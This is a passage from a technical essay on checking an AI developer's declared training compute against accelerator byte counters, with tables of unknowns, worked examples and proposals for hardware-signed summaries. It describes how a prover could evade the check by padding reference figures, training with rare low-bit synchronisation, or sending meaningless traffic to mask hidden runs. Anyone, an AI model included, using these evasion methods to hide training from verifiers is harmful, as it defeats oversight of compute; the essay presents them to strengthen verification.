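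A prover could corrupt a byte reference in the same way. If padding raised the measured traffic from 32 to 33 GB per step, the verifier would expect an extra 250 TB over the run, and the prover could use that allowance for other traffic. Testing the monitor on known training does not reliably expose such corruption. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included a little training. As a result, the monitor missed training that shared the chip with inference, but it still flagged almost all training that ran alone. For bytes, the verifier could compare the reference with the formula and ask the prover to explain any excess.

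### Explaining a mismatch

Suppose the counters show 12 PB per accelerator instead of 8 PB. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | Training compute (FLOP) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ZeRO stage 3 | 4.8 × 10²² | software settings |
| ZeRO stage 1 with 4-byte gradients and 2-byte parameters | 4.8 × 10²² | software settings, communication logs |
| 12 billion parameters | 7.2 × 10²² | checkpoint size |
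| 1.5 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²² | step log, time the chips were busy |

In the first two cases, the prover described the software wrongly but declared the correct compute. In the other two, the run was 50% larger than declared. The verifier can't tell from the byte total which explanation is right, so a mismatch is a reason to ask questions but not yet evidence of a violation.

Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. The verifier first asks for clarification, then investigates the chips or staff involved, then asks for more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, it can demand that the prover turn off its clusters during the investigation. Checking the settings and one checkpoint would probably be enough for the 12 PB reading.

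### The same run with 20 TB

Suppose the prover trains the same model on the same tokens but synchronizes every 100 steps and uses 4 bits per value. There are 2,500 exchanges of 8 GB, so each accelerator sends 20 TB. A verifier who assumed two-byte gradients and an exchange at every step would calculate 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is too low by a factor of 400.

The prover could declare a run that fits this reading. At 32 GB per step, 20 TB corresponds to 625 steps and 2.5 billion tokens. The declaration would pass the byte check, and only other evidence would show that it was false.

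The most useful such evidence is how long the chips were busy. Baker and colleagues describe a form of compute accounting in which the verifier converts declared operations into chip-hours and compares them with the hours the chips were active. Shavit puts an H100's peak speed at 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent of that speed, 1,024 accelerators would need about 33 hours for the real run and 5 minutes for the declared one. The prover would have to explain the remaining time and might call it inference, which produces no gradient traffic to check the claim against. The verifier would then need a way to recognize training directly, such as Kimpson's current sensor.

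Chip time is only a rough measure of compute because utilization varies widely. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. This repetition does not change the number of gradient bytes, so a byte estimate corresponds to the declared figure, not the chips' total operations.

The 20 TB case also assumes that all 1,024 accelerators train separately between exchanges, which would probably produce a poor model. A more practical arrangement would synchronize the eight accelerators in each server at every step, and the servers with each other every 100 steps. Even with 4-bit exchanges, each accelerator would then send about 1.75 PB over NVLink, so meters on the accelerators would record far more than 20 TB.

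### How far each unknown shifts the estimate

The next table starts from the simplest reading of a byte total, which assumes two-byte values, ring synchronization at every step, a batch of 4 million tokens, and many copies of the model, with one on each accelerator. The factor is the true training compute divided by the estimate.

| Unknown | If in fact | Factor | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
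| Synchronization interval | 100 steps | 100 | step log; separate meters within and between groups |
| Accelerators per copy | 128 | 128 | activation traffic; checkpoint size |
| Global batch | 1 million or 64 million tokens | 0.25 or 16 | data log; tensor-parallel bytes, if any |
| Gradient and parameter format | 4 and 2 bytes, or 4 bits for both | 0.67 or 4 | software settings; supervised rerun |
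| Sharding | stage 3 with one pass or four | 0.67 or 0.22 | software settings |
| Addition in switches | NVLS in servers of eight, or SHARP throughout a large group | 1.5 or 2 | NCCL logs; switch counters |
| Number of copies | two | 2 | layout; addresses of communicating chips |
| Parameters used per token | 37 of 671 billion, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 0.06 | model settings |
| Parameters trained | LoRA at rank 16 | about 85 | training code; saved weights |
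| Accelerators missing from the list | half | 2 | chip registry; inspection |
| Counter unit | InfiniBand count mistaken for bytes | 4 | test transfer of known size |

When several of these factors apply at once, they multiply. The factor of 400 in the previous example combines an interval of 100 with 4-bit values.

The earlier 20 TB reading, with one copy per accelerator, can show how much a declaration helps. Suppose the batch could be anywhere from 1 to 16 million tokens, the interval from 1 to 100 steps, and the format from 4 bits for everything to stage 3 with four-byte gradients and two-byte parameters. Each row adds one confirmed fact to those above it.

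| What the verifier has confirmed | Lowest compute (FLOP) | Highest compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte total only | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| Chips were busy for 33 hours | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Batch of 4 million tokens | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 × 10²² |
| 4-bit values, ordinary data parallelism | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Interval of 100 steps | 4.8 × 10²² | 4.8 × 10²² |

Without a declaration, the range spans a factor of almost 13,000. If the verifier confirms every declared fact, only measurement error remains, perhaps a few percent. An unconfirmed declaration also gives a single number, but the verifier has to trust the prover that it is correct.

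Always assuming the worst case would be unfair to honest provers. Multiplying the ordinary compute estimate for 8 PB by 400 gives 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost twice the EU threshold, for a run that used less than a two-hundredth of that threshold. Chip time would rule out the higher figure, since 1,024 accelerators would need about seven months at full speed to reach it. Baker and colleagues see a similar risk in compute accounting, where conservative assumptions can leave an honest prover unable to account for its own chip time.

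### Errors in both directions

Even with an accurate declaration, the counters will differ somewhat from the prediction.

**Restarts.** After a failure, the software reloads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, a failure repeats 500 steps on average and adds 16 TB to each accelerator's total. At the failure rate of the Llama 3.1 405B run, 1,024 accelerators would have fewer than one failure in 33 hours, but a run of several months would have many. A restart can also lower the total if it resets a counter, or if the operator replaces an accelerator and loses its reading. The rule being checked should specify whether repeated steps count as training compute.

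If the network cards in the invented run had to resend 1 percent of their traffic, the byte total would rise by about 10 TB, or 0.12 percent.

The counters add up everything an accelerator sends, so they don't separate jobs that share a chip. Two models of 4 billion parameters, each trained on 1 trillion tokens with the same batch size, would together produce the same 8 PB as the declared model. The estimate of total compute would be right, but each model would have used only half of it, which matters if a legal threshold applies to individual models. An inference job on the same chips would add compute but almost no gradient bytes.

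Developers regularly evaluate a model during training. These evaluations need only the forward pass, so they add almost nothing to the byte total when each accelerator holds a full copy of the model. If tensor parallelism splits the model across accelerators, evaluations add activation traffic. Evaluating on 20 billion tokens would then add as much of this traffic as training on 10 billion, so a verifier who estimated training tokens from it would overestimate them.

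If the model were a mixture of experts that used only 1.3 billion of its 8 billion parameters per token, its gradient traffic could still be 8 PB, but its compute would be 7.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a sixth of the estimate. The verifier would also have to subtract the traffic between experts from the byte total.

Most of these errors are small for a dense model, but a well-disguised run also produces little traffic. If the verifier accepts a difference of 2 percent from the predicted 8 PB, it allows 160 TB of unexplained traffic. That is enough for eight runs like the 20 TB one, although each would need its own 33 hours of chip time. A total that matches the declaration therefore can't rule out a second large run on the same chips, and even a low total can't rule out a large run.

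### Producing the right total without the training

A high total is equally weak proof that training took place. Inference servers can produce a high total by transferring cached prompts, and a prover can generate traffic on purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that provers may overstate the compute in their declared work to leave room for hidden work. A prover could do the same with bytes by declaring the 8-billion-parameter run and having the accelerators exchange meaningless data while they compute something else. At full speed, sending the declared 7 PB over NVLink takes 4.3 hours, and sending the 0.99 PB over a 400 Gbit/s network takes 5.5 hours, so both would fit into 33 hours.

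To detect this, the verifier needs more than the byte count. In Shavit's scheme, the verifier picks random pairs of consecutive saved versions of the model and repeats the training between them on a small cluster that both sides trust. Random data would not reproduce the saved versions.

Another approach is to keep evidence of the traffic's contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all data entering or leaving a data center, so that the prover can later show that its declared work matches that traffic. Because the device sits on the data center's external connection, it could expose false exchanges between sites but would not record exchanges inside one. Baker and colleagues consider taps closer to the chips, but calculate that each would fill a 1 TB drive in roughly 0.1 to 10 seconds. They would have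 to sample the data or process it immediately, whereas a byte total takes up only a few bytes.

### What the totals disclose

Developers often keep their training methods secret, but others can infer something about them from the byte total alone. If a company has published its model's size as 8 billion parameters and its training data as 1 trillion tokens, a competitor who learns the 8 PB figure and assumes ordinary data parallelism can work out that the run took 250,000 steps with a batch of 4 million tokens. A total of 20 TB would suggest that the company had found a way to train with very little communication.

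Frequent readings reveal much more. *NVBleed* (2025) describes attacks on older NVIDIA V100-era machines, in which a spy program recorded NVLink byte counters and delays on the links. With two accelerators, the program could usually identify which of 18 applications was running. A separate test was to identify which of 50 animated characters the accelerators were drawing. Even at one reading per second, the program scored above 40 percent on a combined measure of accuracy, compared with 2 percent for guessing.

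Records of individual transfers also expose the layout. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025) used network records with the sender, receiver, size and time of each transfer to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose operators could not see customers' settings. They report that one minute of records was enough to identify every job in their tests and distinguish its data-parallel from its pipeline traffic. A verifier who collected such records to count accelerators would therefore also learn about the developer's methods.

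For the basic check, the verifier needs only the byte totals at the start and end of the run, plus a few readings in between to detect resets. The intermediate readings can stay on the prover's site in a form that the prover cannot alter. The declaration is harder to keep confidential because it states the batch size, gradient format and synchronization interval.

One solution is to make the comparison inside protected hardware and release only the result. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose enclosing each AI chip together with a second processor that can monitor all data entering and leaving the chip. These processors could combine their records and sign a statement that a model took less than a certain amount of compute, without revealing the exact amount. The design depends on tamper-proof enclosures that still need development.

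For the invented run, a signed summary could state that the totals from 1,024 listed accelerators were within 2 percent of those in a declaration with a particular hash, and that the declared compute was below 10²³ FLOP. Like a signed counter reading, it would also need the firmware version, a fresh random number from the verifier, and the dates of the run. The parties should agree on the compute limit in advance, because a verifier who could repeat the question with different limits could halve the possible range each time and narrow down the exact figure.

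A summary this short helps little when the check fails, because the verifier can't tell whether the total was 1 percent outside the margin or 400 times too small. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a yes-or-no result and releasing more information only if an investigation requires it. After a failed check, the hardware could first report the rough size of the mismatch, then the totals for each type of link, and the declared settings only if those did not resolve the question.
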